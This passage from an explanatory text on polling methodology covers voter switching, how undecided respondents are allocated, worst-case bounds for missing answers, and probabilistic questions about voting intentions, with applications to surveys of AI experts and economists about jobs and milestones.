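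By the third debate of 2012, Democrats were again as willing to answer the Xbox survey as they had been before the first. An early survey taken during a good week for one side is therefore likely to overstate that side's support, even if the sample is large.

### Do steadier voters make early polls better?

Griffin argues that, all else being equal, early polls should come closer to the result if more people decide early and stick to their decision. He acknowledges that other influences could work in the opposite direction. A poll's accuracy depends as much on how lopsided the switching is as on how much of it there is. The table applies the formula for two candidates to Griffin's two rates of switching.

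| Share who switch | Change in lead if they split 50–50 | 60–40 | 75–25 | All one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 7% | 0 | 2.8 | 7 | 14 |

If switchers split between the candidates in the same proportion, less switching means a smaller error. But the lead changes more when 4% of voters switch and three-quarters of them go the same way than when 7% switch and split 60 to 40.

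Early polls may also get no better at predicting the winner when fewer voters change their minds. If 4% of voters switch candidates, 60% of them in one direction and 40% in the other, the lead changes by 1.6 points, slightly more than Trump's popular-vote margin in 2024. If elections become closer as voters become steadier, early polls can be off by fewer points and still be wrong about the winner just as often.

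Australia's 2025 election shows how lopsided switching can reverse an early lead. Jackman's *Turnaround* followed a panel from late 2024 until after the vote in May 2025. In January and February the Coalition led Labor by 39.5% to 29.9%, but Labor won more first-preference votes, by 34.6% to 31.8%. About 23% of the electorate switched between parties, or 39% including moves into or out of the group who were undecided or cast no valid vote. In the 2019 panel, Labor's gains and losses had almost canceled out. In 2025, 12% of the Coalition's early supporters went to Labor, while only 5% of Labor's went to the Coalition. Since the Coalition also started with more supporters, more than three-quarters of those who switched between the two went to Labor.

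Not all of the gap between the early 2025 polls and the result came from voters switching. Australians rank the candidates, and the two-party count shows how the vote divides between Labor and the Coalition once the other candidates are eliminated. Goot found in *The polls* that all ten final polls understated Labor on this count, by an average of 2.9 points. If the January polls also understated Labor, part of its apparent recovery was support it already had. Jackman therefore puts the real movement at between 4.3 and 7.3 points.

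Griffin's evidence that American voters have become steadier is also limited, because it compares only two elections, one in a presidential year and one in a midterm year, when fewer people vote and those who do are probably more committed. The panel members were also several years older the second time, and Le Pennec and Pons found that older voters settle earlier and that the amount of late deciding in the United States has been very stable for about 70 years. The second finding neither supports nor contradicts Griffin's claim, because they studied the last 60 days before an election and he studied periods of about a year or more.

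The switching Griffin found is also probably too rare to explain the large errors of the past. If 7% of voters switched, almost nine in ten of them would have to move in the same direction to cause the 11-point average error of early presidential polls. Voters may have switched more often in earlier decades, but other sources of error probably contributed a good deal. In Griffin's figures, the share of stable voters rose by 11 points between the two elections, 3 because fewer people switched and 8 because fewer had been unsure.

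## Undecided respondents and missing answers

In the invented survey of 1,000 people, A has 46%, B has 40% and 14% are undecided. Depending on how the undecided people split between them, A can finish with 46% to 60% and B with 40% to 54%. They tie if B gets 10 of the 14 undecided points, or about 71%.

### Worst-case bounds

These ranges are worst-case bounds, a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing answers. It starts by splitting A's total into two parts:

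A's share = (share who answered × A's share among them) + (share who did not answer × A's share among them)

The survey provides every number needed to calculate A's overall support except A's share among the people who gave no answer. That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and these two extremes give the lower and upper bounds on A's overall support. Among the 86% who named a choice, 53.5% prefer A, so the lower bound is 0.86 × 53.5%, or 46%. The upper bound is 14 points higher, or 60%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing answers, and interviewing more people doesn't reduce it.

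The bounds still hold if some of the undecided don't vote, but they may fail if people who named a choice change their minds or if the sample is inaccurate. Allowing 3 points of sampling error at each end widens A's range to between 43% and 63%.

The same calculation works for people who never took part. In the New York Times/Siena College poll of summer 2024, 98.6% of the voters callers tried to reach gave no interview. Among respondents who chose Trump or Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. Dominitz and Manski assume nothing about everyone else and estimate his share at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

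This range allows for all non-respondents supporting the same candidate, which nobody seriously believes. Fairly mild assumptions narrow it a lot. If Trump's support among non-respondents is between 30% and 70%, the error falls to 19.7 points. If it is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The calculation is useful because it shows which part of an estimate comes from the interviews and which part from the pollster's assumptions.

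### Rules for sharing out the undecided

Pollsters and forecasters who want a single figure need a rule for handling undecided respondents. The table applies the usual rules to the invented survey. The last row treats A as the incumbent and gives B, the challenger, 80% of the undecided.

| Rule | A | B | Lead | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the undecided | 53.5% | 46.5% | A by 7.0 | They will not vote, or will vote like everyone else |
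| Split in proportion | 53.5% | 46.5% | A by 7.0 | They will vote like everyone else |
| Split equally | 53.0% | 47.0% | A by 6.0 | They favor neither side |
| Favor the challenger | 48.8% | 51.2% | B by 2.4 | They have doubts about the incumbent |

An equal split leaves the lead unchanged, so anyone who reports only the lead is implicitly using this rule. It also puts A at 53%, halfway between the worst-case bounds. Dominitz and Manski show that this midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error. Here that error is 7 points, slightly less than the 7.5 points for a proportional split.

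The case for expecting undecided voters to favor the challenger comes from *Incumbent Races* (1989), in which the pollster Nick Panagakis compared 155 final polls with the results, mostly in American statewide races from 1986 and 1988. He concluded that most or all of the undecided had gone to the challenger in 127 races and to the incumbent in 19, and had split equally in the other 9. His explanation is that voters already know the incumbent, so people who still haven't chosen the incumbent late in a campaign probably have doubts. The 28 exceptions give this some support, because in 17 of them the challenger was already well known, often from holding a similar office, or the incumbent had not been in office long.

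But Panagakis couldn't observe how undecided people voted. He inferred it from the gap between each poll and the result, which also includes every other kind of polling error. In 41 of the 127 races, the incumbent finished below their share in the poll. Undecided voters can't cause such a drop, so some supporters must have switched or the poll must have been wrong. Most of the polls behind his rule were taken in the last two weeks of the campaign, whereas many people who are undecided a year before an election may not have heard of the challenger yet.

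Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, tested the proportional and equal splits on American presidential elections, using 1,905 state polls from the last 35 days of the 2004 to 2016 campaigns. They built on the model that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had used to measure total polling error to estimate how much of the bias was linked to the number of undecided voters. The table gives averages across states, with bias in percentage points on a candidate's share.

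| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided on election day | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Bias from all sources | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Bias linked to undecided voters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Without the bias linked to undecided voters, the election-day bias in 2016 would have been 1.1 points, about the same as the total bias in earlier years. Splitting undecided voters between the candidates, either proportionally or equally, would not have solved the problem. The proportional split worked better in Iowa and California, and the equal split worked better in Maine and Alaska.

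Forecasters also could not have learned from the previous election which way the undecided would go. In 2012 undecided voters seem to have leaned towards the Democrat in strongly Republican states, while in 2016 they leaned towards Trump in close states and even more in strongly Democratic ones. Bon and colleagues recommend simulating many possible splits, so that a forecast becomes less certain when more people are undecided. Some forecasters had already partly allowed for this. In 2016 the Huffington Post assumed that a third of the undecided would not vote and another third would go to the candidates, and it added the rest to the margin of error.

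The estimate of 2.1 points for 2016 is probably too high. If 5.5% of voters are undecided, nearly nine in ten of them must choose the same candidate to raise that candidate's share 2.1 points above what an even split would give. Undecided voters broke heavily for Trump in some states, but probably not by that much. Other errors, such as a shortage of Trump supporters in the samples, may have been larger in the states where many people were undecided. Bon and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association and can't establish the cause.

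### Recording which parties a voter is still considering

A conventional poll records the same "don't know" for someone torn between two left-wing parties as for someone with no idea at all. Before the German federal election of September 2021, the statisticians Dominik Kreiss and Thomas Augustin worked with the polling company Civey on an alternative, described in *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-Election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters* (Kreiss and Augustin, 2021). Civey asked people whether they were certain of their choice, and those who weren't could list every party they were still considering.

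| Time before the election | Respondents | Still considering several parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 5,076 | 1,311 | 26% |
| One month | 5,001 | 837 | 17% |
| One week | 4,730 | 533 | 11% |

A later paper, *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents* (Kreiss and Augustin, 2023), puts the share two months before the election at 22.8%, so "about a quarter" is as precise as the evidence allows. Each wave was a separate sample, so the results don't show how individual voters narrowed down their lists. People who had already voted by post may also account for part of the fall.

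A week before the election, most undecided voters were each choosing between just two parties. The largest group was deciding between the Social Democrats and the Greens, and the next largest between the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, a pro-business party.

Lists like these narrow the worst-case bounds. A party's lower bound is the share of voters who have settled on it, and its upper bound adds only the people who still have it on their list. In an invented example, 25% of voters have settled on party X and 15% on party Y, while 8% are undecided between the two. X can get between 25% and 33%, and Y between 15% and 23%, however many people are undecided between other parties. A coalition of X and Y gets exactly 48% from these three groups, because the 8% will vote for one of its members. In a conventional poll, those 8% would have made the coalition's total uncertain too.

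In the German data from the last week, two of the possible coalitions had a majority even in their worst case, and at least six had one in their best case. Kreiss and Augustin also calculated narrower bounds by assuming that between 20% and 80% of each undecided group would choose any given party on its list. In the invented example, this reduces X's range to between 26.6% and 31.4%. In the German data, it raises the number of coalitions with a majority even in their worst case to three. The limits of 20% and 80% are a judgement that cannot be tested with the survey data.

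To get a single forecast, Kreiss and Augustin assumed that undecided people would choose among the parties they listed as decided voters of similar age, sex and background did. One week before the election, this forecast differed only slightly from one that left out undecided people. The differences were larger in the earlier waves, when more people were undecided.

The method adds little in a two-candidate race, where an undecided voter who intends to vote can only be choosing between those two. It is more useful in multiparty systems and requires just one more question. But Civey's respondents were online volunteers, so its figures for undecided voters depend on how well it corrected for who took part.

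### Indecision that polls hide

The size of the undecided share also depends on how hard pollsters push for an answer. David Moore, a former senior editor of the Gallup Poll, argues in iMediaEthics' *The Myth of Voter Volatility* that most American polls greatly understate it. Pollsters ask how people would vote if the election were held today and don't offer "unsure" as an option, so people who haven't thought about it name whoever comes to mind. In early April 2012, polls reported that fewer than 10% of voters were undecided. Moore thinks the true figure was probably 30% to 40%. He blames these hasty answers for much of the movement in the polls, which that month ranged from a 9-point lead for Obama to a 3-point lead for Romney.

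Moore's main evidence is a Gallup experiment from September 1996. Before asking people whom they would vote for, interviewers asked whether they had settled on a candidate, and 40% said they had not.

Another pollster replied with evidence from the New Jersey presidential primaries of February 2008. *To Decide or not to decide* (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2008) reports on follow-up interviews with people who had taken part in polls about a week and about a month before the vote. Of those who had voted, 23% said they had decided in the last three days, and another 37% within the last month. These figures seem to support Moore, but about half of those who said they had decided in the last three days had already named the candidate they went on to vote for. In the earlier polls, 77% of them had named a candidate, and only a third of these later changed their choice. Among all voters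 who had named a candidate, five in six kept to that choice.

Like Monmouth, Le Pennec and Pons found that more people say they decided during the campaign than actually changed their answers. People may feel undecided while leaning towards the candidate they will eventually choose, and a pollster who presses them for an answer picks up that leaning.

Monmouth also calculated that 38% of the likely voters in its earlier polls were volatile in some way, close to Gallup's 40%. More than half of this group stayed home. The rest had switched candidates (12% of the sample) or been undecided (6%), and the switches mostly canceled out.

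A primary is a fairly demanding test, because voters can't rely on party loyalty when all the candidates belong to the same party. But Monmouth's earliest interviews took place less than four weeks before the vote, so they don't show whether hasty answers given seven months ahead, Moore's concern in 2012, predict votes equally well.

Worst-case bounds are too narrow when some respondents who state a preference are still undecided. Suppose the researchers in the invented survey had first asked whether people had made up their minds, and 40% had said no. If the rest divided as before, A would have 32% and B 28%, and A could end anywhere from 32% to 72%. The same voters could produce bounds 14 points wide if the questionnaire treats leanings as firm choices, or 40 points wide if it ignores them. Pollsters can avoid both mistakes by recording which way people lean and how firmly, for example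 by asking how likely they are to switch.

### Missing answers from experts

In surveys of AI experts, most missing answers are from people who never replied. The large surveys of conference authors had response rates of 15% to 21%. At a 20% response rate, the worst-case bounds on any percentage are 80 points apart. A median date has no bounds. If 20 of 100 researchers say when they expect a milestone, the other 80 are a majority, so their answers could put the median in any year.

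Experts who take part may also skip the questions that matter most. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues excluded another 12 because the probabilities they gave for an event happening by a given date did not rise for later dates, as they must, and two because their answers were unintelligible. That left 296 usable sets of forecasts.

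A technical fault accounts for an unknown number of the 214, because it left some questions out of the questionnaires sent to part of the sample. The researchers later sent out a corrected version. People who weren't shown some questions are probably much like everyone else, so leaving them out does little harm. Those who saw the questions and skipped them may have felt they had no basis for a forecast, and their views could be quite different.

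To see roughly how much the missing answers could shift the median, suppose each of the 524 respondents had a single date in mind. The median would be about the 262nd date, counting from the earliest. If all 228 missing dates were earlier than the 296 known ones, the median would be about the 34th known date. If they were all later, it would be about the 262nd. The span between those two covers most of the range of opinion among the people who answered. If the fault accounted for 100 of the missing answers and those could safely be ignored, the median would lie between about the 84th and the 212th known date.

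Some surveys also let experts say that they are not sure. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024 about the next 20 years. In the full results (Pew Research Center, *Topline*, 2025), 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States, 33% expected not much difference, 19% expected more jobs and 10% were not sure. If the unsure experts had had to choose, the share expecting fewer jobs could have been from 39% to 49%, and the share expecting not much difference from 33% to 43%. The two would have tied at 41% if eight of the ten undecided points had gone to "not much difference" and two to "fewer jobs".

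Non-response leaves far more room for error. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people who had presented or published at AI conferences, and about 13% completed the survey. Among everyone it emailed, the share expecting fewer jobs could in theory be anywhere from 5% to 92%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Pew reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the experts, but says the results represent only the people who responded.

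A more realistic calculation, following Dominitz and Manski, might assume that non-respondents' answers differ from respondents' by no more than 10 points. The share expecting fewer jobs would then be between 30% and 48%, and the share expecting not much difference between 24% and 42%, so it would still be unclear which view was more common.

Whether 10 points is enough is a matter of judgement, but only quite an unusual set of respondents would produce a larger error. One of the widest gaps in Pew's sample was between men and women, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI's overall effect on the country to be positive. Even 20 points too many men in the sample would have shifted the total by only about 5 points. The error could be larger if people's views on AI affect whether they reply.

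Experts choose "not sure" less often than the public does. When asked about the overall number of jobs, 16% of American adults were not sure, compared with 10% of experts. For particular occupations, the figure was 13% to 26% among the public and 2% to 6% among experts. Oddly, experts were more often unsure about the total than about any single occupation, possibly because the total also depends on jobs that don't exist yet. The low figures for single occupations reflect experts' willingness to give an answer, not whether their answers are right.

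Economists have been much less willing to do so. In May 2026 the Clark Center, a research center at the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many highly skilled workers, while 36% were uncertain. Some of the uncertainty may come from the wording. Clark Center for Global Markets' *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a "substantial" effect as one large enough to matter for the behavior involved, so each economist has to decide how big a rise in unemployment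 would count.

Worst-case bounds would put the share of economists who agree that AI will cause a large rise in unemployment anywhere from under 10% to roughly 75%. But this treats every "uncertain" as a hidden yes or no. Undecided voters who turn out have to pick a candidate, whereas an economist who thinks the chances are about even, or that it is too early to tell, never has to choose. Dropping the uncertain answers would be worse. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining economists disagreed, so a mostly uncertain panel would appear fairly confident that AI will not cause such a rise.

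## Asking people how likely they are to switch

To find out how firm people's choices are, pollsters can ask them for the probability that they will switch, or that they will end up voting for each candidate.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A yes-or-no answer reveals little about future behavior even when people know themselves perfectly. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, imagined respondents who know the exact chance that they will do something and say yes whenever it is above one half. Suppose a share q says yes. Each of these people has a chance of between 50% and 100%, so together they add between q/2 and q to the share of the population who will act. The people who say no each have a chance of between 0% and 50%, and they add between zero and (1 − q)/2. Adding up the low figures and then the high figures gives the bounds:

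q/2 ≤ share who act ≤ (1 + q)/2

If 60% of people say they will do something, the share who actually do it can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The range is always 50 points wide, however many people answer, and this holds for any yes-or-no question about plans, including whether a firm plans to start using AI. In Manski's simplest example, everyone has a 51% chance of acting, so they are all right to say yes even though only about half of them act.

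A gap between intentions and behavior therefore doesn't show that people are bad at predicting what they will do. In a 1970 American survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, but only 34% had done so by 1975. The demographers who analyzed the survey suggested that the women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be for having children. But 34% is within the bounds of 20% to 70%, so the women's answers could have been the best possible predictions.

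Manski also found results outside the bounds. In autumn 1973 researchers asked Americans from the high school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses and 33% were, well within the bounds of 22% and 72%. But 17% expected to be taking vocational courses and only 5% were, below the lower bound of 9%. Since Manski could not think of an event that would have changed so many plans at once, many of these men had probably misjudged their own chances.

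Most election polls ask how people would vote if the election were today. Manski calls this a forced choice and argues that it is less useful for forecasting than asking how people expect to vote. A voter might back a candidate today but think that something will probably come out before the election that changes their choice.

### The Juster scale

The economist F. Thomas Juster had already proposed asking people how likely they are to buy, rather than whether they intend to. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) argued that households with a small chance of buying a car will say they don't intend to buy one, but there are so many of these households that they make most of the purchases. In an invented example, 5% of households intend to buy a car and 60% of them do, while 6% of the other households also buy one, so 8.7% of all households buy a car. If the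 rate among the other households rises to 8%, purchases go up by more than a fifth, but the share of households that say they intend to buy is still 5%.

Juster tested the idea with the US Census Bureau in July 1964. The random sample of about 800 households had just answered an ordinary survey of buying intentions. Interviewers returned a few days later with a card showing eleven possible answers, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" through "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". In January 1965 they asked the same households what they had bought.

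The stated chances explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the yes-or-no intentions. Among households that gave the same chance, those that had earlier said yes and those that had said no were equally likely to buy a car. About 10% of the sample had answered "don't know" to the intentions question, but all of them stated a chance.

The scale did less well at predicting total purchases. The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one. Juster points out that strikes in the car industry had made new cars scarce that autumn, so the true error was probably larger. But according to *Are experts better than potential users*, the scale tends to predict too many purchases in markets where people regularly buy several competing brands. A forecaster therefore needs past results for the same kind of decision before correcting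 an average.

### Stated chances in elections

Janet Hoek and Philip Gendall, marketing researchers in New Zealand, applied Juster's scale to voting in the early 1990s. When there are more than two parties, people tend to give chances that add up to more than 100%. Hoek and Gendall divided each chance by the person's total, so answers of 60%, 40% and 20% for three parties became 50%, 33% and 17%.

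The evidence on whether this improves forecasts is mixed. *Some Effects of Question Wording and Question Administration* (Hoek, 1996) compared several kinds of question before New Zealand's 1993 general election. The scale reduced the number of undecided respondents but didn't make the estimates of party support more accurate. An ordinary question did better when Hoek split the undecided between the parties in proportion to each party's support. The scale did predict turnout well.

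Flannelly, Flannelly and McLeod, in *Reducing Undecided Voters and Other Sources of Error in Election Surveys*, report better results from nine telephone surveys that asked both kinds of question. With the forced-choice question, 29% of voters were undecided on average, and the forecast of the winner's share was off by 7.4 points. With stated chances, 11% were undecided, and the error was 4.1 points with Hoek and Gendall's correction or 2.4 points without it. The same people answered both questions, so an unlucky sample would have harmed both forecasts. But there were only nine surveys, and the study checked only the winner's share. More people clearly answer when given the scale, but these two studies don't settle whether the extra answers make a forecast better.

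The most detailed evidence is from the United States. *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election* (Delavande and Manski, 2010) surveyed an online panel run by RAND. Every two weeks from early August to late October 2008, panel members gave the percent chance that they would vote and, if they did, the chances that they would choose Barack Obama, John McCain or somebody else. They also answered ordinary polling questions, and after the election they reported whether and how they had voted. The table compares the chances they gave in the second half of September with the votes they later reported.

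| Stated chance of voting for Obama | Respondents | Share of those who voted who chose Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 631 | 2% |
| 11–20% | 31 | 9% |
| 21–30% | 41 | 23% |
| 31–40% | 42 | 31% |
| 41–49% | 16 | 71% |
| 50% | 74 | 53% |
| 51–59% | 13 | 92% |
| 60–69% | 34 | 78% |
| 70–79% | 31 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 37 | 91% |
| 90–100% | 512 | 98% |

Nearly four in five people put their chance of voting for Obama at 10% or less or at 90% or more, and almost all of them voted accordingly. The groups in between are small, so the odd results at 41–49% and 51–59% may be random variation. Overall, people who gave a higher chance were much more likely to vote for him.

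Delavande and Manski also measured how well each kind of question predicted individual votes. Their error measure is zero for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for giving everybody a 50% chance. In early August the stated chances had an error of 0.223, against 0.240 for the ordinary questions. By late October the ordinary questions were better, at 0.140 against 0.157. Using both together worked best throughout. Stated chances therefore seem most useful in early surveys, when more people are unsure, though their advantage in August was modest.

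The panel was an unusually favorable group for such a test because its members were used to answering surveys and 90% reported voting, compared with national turnout of about 62%. Their answers were also less accurate in total than the table might suggest. In September, their average stated chance of voting for Obama was 46%, but 49% of the members who voted chose him. The financial crisis that autumn may have moved some of them toward him.

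RAND asked for percent chances again in 2012, in the panel that Gelman and colleagues compared with their Xbox data. Along with the panel's stable membership, this wording may help explain why Obama's share held up better after the first debate in RAND's panel than in Pew's polls. If a supporter's chance of voting for Obama drops from 90% to 80%, his total share falls slightly, whereas an ordinary poll records either no change or a complete switch.

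### How recent British polls ask about likelihood

Lord Ashcroft's polls are a recent British example. They count anyone who gives themselves at least a 50% chance of voting for a party as its supporter, and weight these people by how likely they say they are to turn out. Ashcroft has tended to find Reform UK a few points lower than other pollsters. His explanation is that people may readily choose Reform in an imaginary election tomorrow but become less sure when they think about a real one in two or three years.

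Ashcroft's wording avoids the forced choice that Manski criticized, but his way of counting discards much of the extra information. Somebody who gives Labour a 55% chance counts as much as somebody who gives it 100%, and a voter who divides their chances 45, 40 and 15 isn't counted for any party. Averaging the chances would keep this information. Ashcroft does use the full answers to study how strong each party's support is and which other parties its voters are considering, and he says the question was never meant as a precision tool.

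Verbal scales are harder still to turn into a forecast. Ipsos' *Sky Battle for the Right* (2026) asked 2,518 British adults how likely they were to vote for each of five parties. The shares who were "fairly likely" or "very likely" ranged from 25% for the Liberal Democrats to 32% for Reform and added up to 139%, so many people were evidently likely to vote for more than one party. Such phrases also mean different things to different people. In Delavande and Manski's panel, the middle half of those who said they would "probably" vote put their chance of voting between 50% and 90%.

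### Adding stated chances to the invented survey

In the invented survey, A has 46%, B has 40% and 14% are undecided. Suppose the researchers also ask everyone who named a candidate for the chance that they will switch to the other one. A's supporters say 10% on average, and B's say 20%. The expected shares are:

A: 46 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 = 49.4%

B: 40 × 0.8 + 46 × 0.1 = 36.6%

A loses 4.6 points to B but takes 8 from B, so A's expected lead grows from 6 points to 12.8. To draw level, B now needs to win 13.4 of the 14 undecided points, up from 10.

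The stated chances also narrow the range of possible results. Without them, Manski's reasoning establishes only that each decided voter has at least a 50% chance of staying with their choice. A's share could then be as low as 23%, if half of A's supporters leave and nobody joins, or as high as 80%, if A keeps all 46 points and gains half of B's supporters and all the undecided. With the stated chances, A's expected share is between 49.4% and 63.4%, depending only on the undecided.

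### Independent and common switching

The 49.4% figure is an average over possible outcomes, and the actual result may differ noticeably from it. Part of the uncertainty is sampling error, which gives A's expected share a margin of about 2.4 points. The rest depends on whether voters switch independently of each other.

In an electorate of one million divided like the sample, 460,000 people support A and 400,000 support B. If each of them decides separately, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of A's total is:

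√(460,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 400,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 325 votes

That is only 0.03 points of A's share, because in such a large group the people who unexpectedly switch and those who unexpectedly stay almost completely cancel out.

A shift that affects many people at once doesn't cancel out. Suppose bad news for A makes A's supporters 5 percentage points more likely to switch and B's supporters 5 points less likely. Each supporter of either side now has a 15% chance of switching, and A's expected share falls from 49.4% to 45.1%. This 4.3-point drop is more than 100 times the standard deviation that independent switching produces.

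| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone switches | 46.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 |
| Stated chances (10% and 20%) | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 |
| After bad news for A (15% and 15%) | 45.1% | 40.9% | 4.2 |

Even if everyone states their chance of switching accurately, a forecast can be wrong when one event affects many people at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scandal will drive away all of A's supporters, and nothing else could make them leave. Each supporter can correctly state a 10% chance of switching. But either all of them will leave or none will, so a forecast that 10% will leave is always wrong. The survey answers would be the same if each supporter had an independent 10% chance of leaving. To check his bounds against actual behavior, Manski therefore has to assume that later events don't affect too many people in the same way.

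Forecasters have to estimate the size of common shifts from other evidence, such as earlier polls and results. Based on the record of polls at recent British general elections, the polling company YouGov (2026) gives a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within 4 points of YouGov's estimate. This margin covers every kind of polling error, not just late changes of mind. It implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the 0.03 points from independent switching are too small to matter in practice.

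Large shifts shared by many voters happen between elections. PolitPro's *Latest Opinion Poll for the UK Election* (2026) lists Labour at 17% in Ashcroft's March 2026 poll. After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year, Ashcroft had Labour at 28% and the Greens down from 21% to 14%. Some of this may be a change in who answered, but an 11-point rise is far too large to come from voters changing their minds independently.

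### Can people judge their own chances?

Some people answer "50%" when they have no idea what the chances are. In a pilot study of 192 households near Detroit, Juster found a large cluster of answers at the midpoint of his scale. He suspected that the answer card caused this, because "about even chance (50-50)" was the only answer with a number. For the main experiment he put a number next to every answer, and the cluster disappeared.

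Later surveys let people give any percentage. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, reports that people usually round to the nearest 5%, and that 50% is only somewhat more common than neighboring round numbers. In the 2008 panel, 5% of respondents answered exactly 50%, and those of them who voted split almost evenly.

A cluster of answers at 50% has little effect on an average if the true chances of the people in it are spread evenly above and below 50%. It matters more for Ashcroft's method, because he treats 50 as full support, so a person who answers 50 to mean "no idea" can be counted as a party's voter. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, a study of an American survey of health and retirement, treats each answer as a range whose width depends on how the person rounds their other answers. If someone answers only 0, 50 or 100, their "50" could mean anything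 from 25% to 75%.

People can also misjudge how firm their choice is. In the 2008 panel, about 95% of voters who had given Obama a chance of 70% to 89% went on to choose him, so they were firmer than they thought. If both sides underestimate their firmness, the errors partly cancel, but they can still distort a lead. Suppose that only 5% of each side's supporters in the invented survey switch, which is close to the 4% and 7% that Griffin found in the United States. A then gets 45.7% and B gets 40.3%, a lead of 5.4 points rather than the 12.8 implied by the stated chances. Ignoring the possibility of switching would have given a better forecast.

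Stated chances also change with the news. One member of the 2008 panel put the chance of voting for Obama at 0%, 25%, 50% and 0% in the first four interviews and 100% in the last three. Of the 867 people who answered all seven times, 86 wavered between the two sides or were undecided throughout. The votes of the other 781 were almost perfectly predictable. Among the waverers who voted, 59% chose Obama, and their votes would have decided an election held only among panel members.

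When someone answers zero and later becomes certain, it suggests that people don't always allow for news that could change their minds. Repeating the question helps to identify those who don't. When Delavande and Manski added people's August answers to their September ones, the error in predicting individual votes fell from 0.205 to 0.191.

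## Why experts' forecasts differ from voters' intentions

If every voter in an early poll keeps to their choice and the sample is accurate, the poll will match the result, because the result is the total of voters' choices. Their reasons don't have to be good, since people who wrongly believe that a candidate will cut their taxes still vote for that candidate.

An expert's forecast doesn't influence the outcome in this way. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers say that self-driving trucks will carry most freight by 2035, and a year later all say so again. Haulage firms will still decide for their own reasons whether to buy the trucks. The researchers' forecasts may have stayed the same because they knew the subject well enough that the year's news didn't surprise them, or because there was no news worth reacting to. The researchers may also share a mistaken assumption that no event has yet exposed,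 such as that insurers will readily cover driverless trucks.

When voters change their minds, an earlier poll becomes less accurate, but when experts revise a forecast, the earlier one may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the new one may be closer to the truth. So it isn't clear that experts who revise their forecasts less are better forecasters.

### How much a good forecast should move

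Rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expected the coming year's evidence to raise a forecast from 60% to 70%, they should already be saying 70%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this principle to work out how much a forecast should move in total. For a yes-or-no question that will eventually have a definite answer, and a starting forecast of p:

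expected sum of squared revisions = p × (1 − p)

The sum includes the last revision, to 100% or 0%, when the answer becomes known. For a forecast of 60%, the expected total is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If no news arrives before the outcome, the forecast has a 60% chance of rising by 0.4 and a 40% chance of falling by 0.6. The squares of these changes are 0.16 and 0.36, and their weighted average is 0.24. If news arrives halfway and moves the forecast to either 80% or 40%, with equal chances, that revision adds 0.2², or 0.04. Later revisions add an expected 0.16 from 80% or 0.24 from 40%, an average of 0.20, so the expected total is still 0.24.

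The uncertainty in a forecast probability p can be measured by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. While a question is still open, the squared revisions to its forecast so far should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). Researchers can therefore check whether forecasts about 2040 are moving sensibly without waiting until 2040.

Too much movement suggests that forecasters overreact to news or forget what they knew before. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless answers also add movement. If a person's real forecast stays near 60% but each answer is off by a random error, typically 5 percentage points, every revision adds about 0.005. Twelve monthly revisions add 0.06, a quarter of the expected total. In the geopolitical data,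 though, such errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess movement.

Forecasts that change too little suggest that people discount new evidence or cling to their first opinion. The same person can also overreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. An expert might therefore respond too much to a stream of minor product announcements and too little to a real breakthrough.

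One record with little movement is weak evidence, however. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they commit a gaffe. Suppose the politician has a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without one. If there is no gaffe, a rational forecast climbs from 50% to 100% in steps of less than a percentage point, and the squared revisions add up to about 0.003. If there is a gaffe, the forecast falls to zero, and the total averages about 0.5. Someone who saw only the campaign without a gaffe might wrongly accuse the forecaster of ignoring the news. Excessive movement is easier to detect in one record. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, more than ten times the expected amount.

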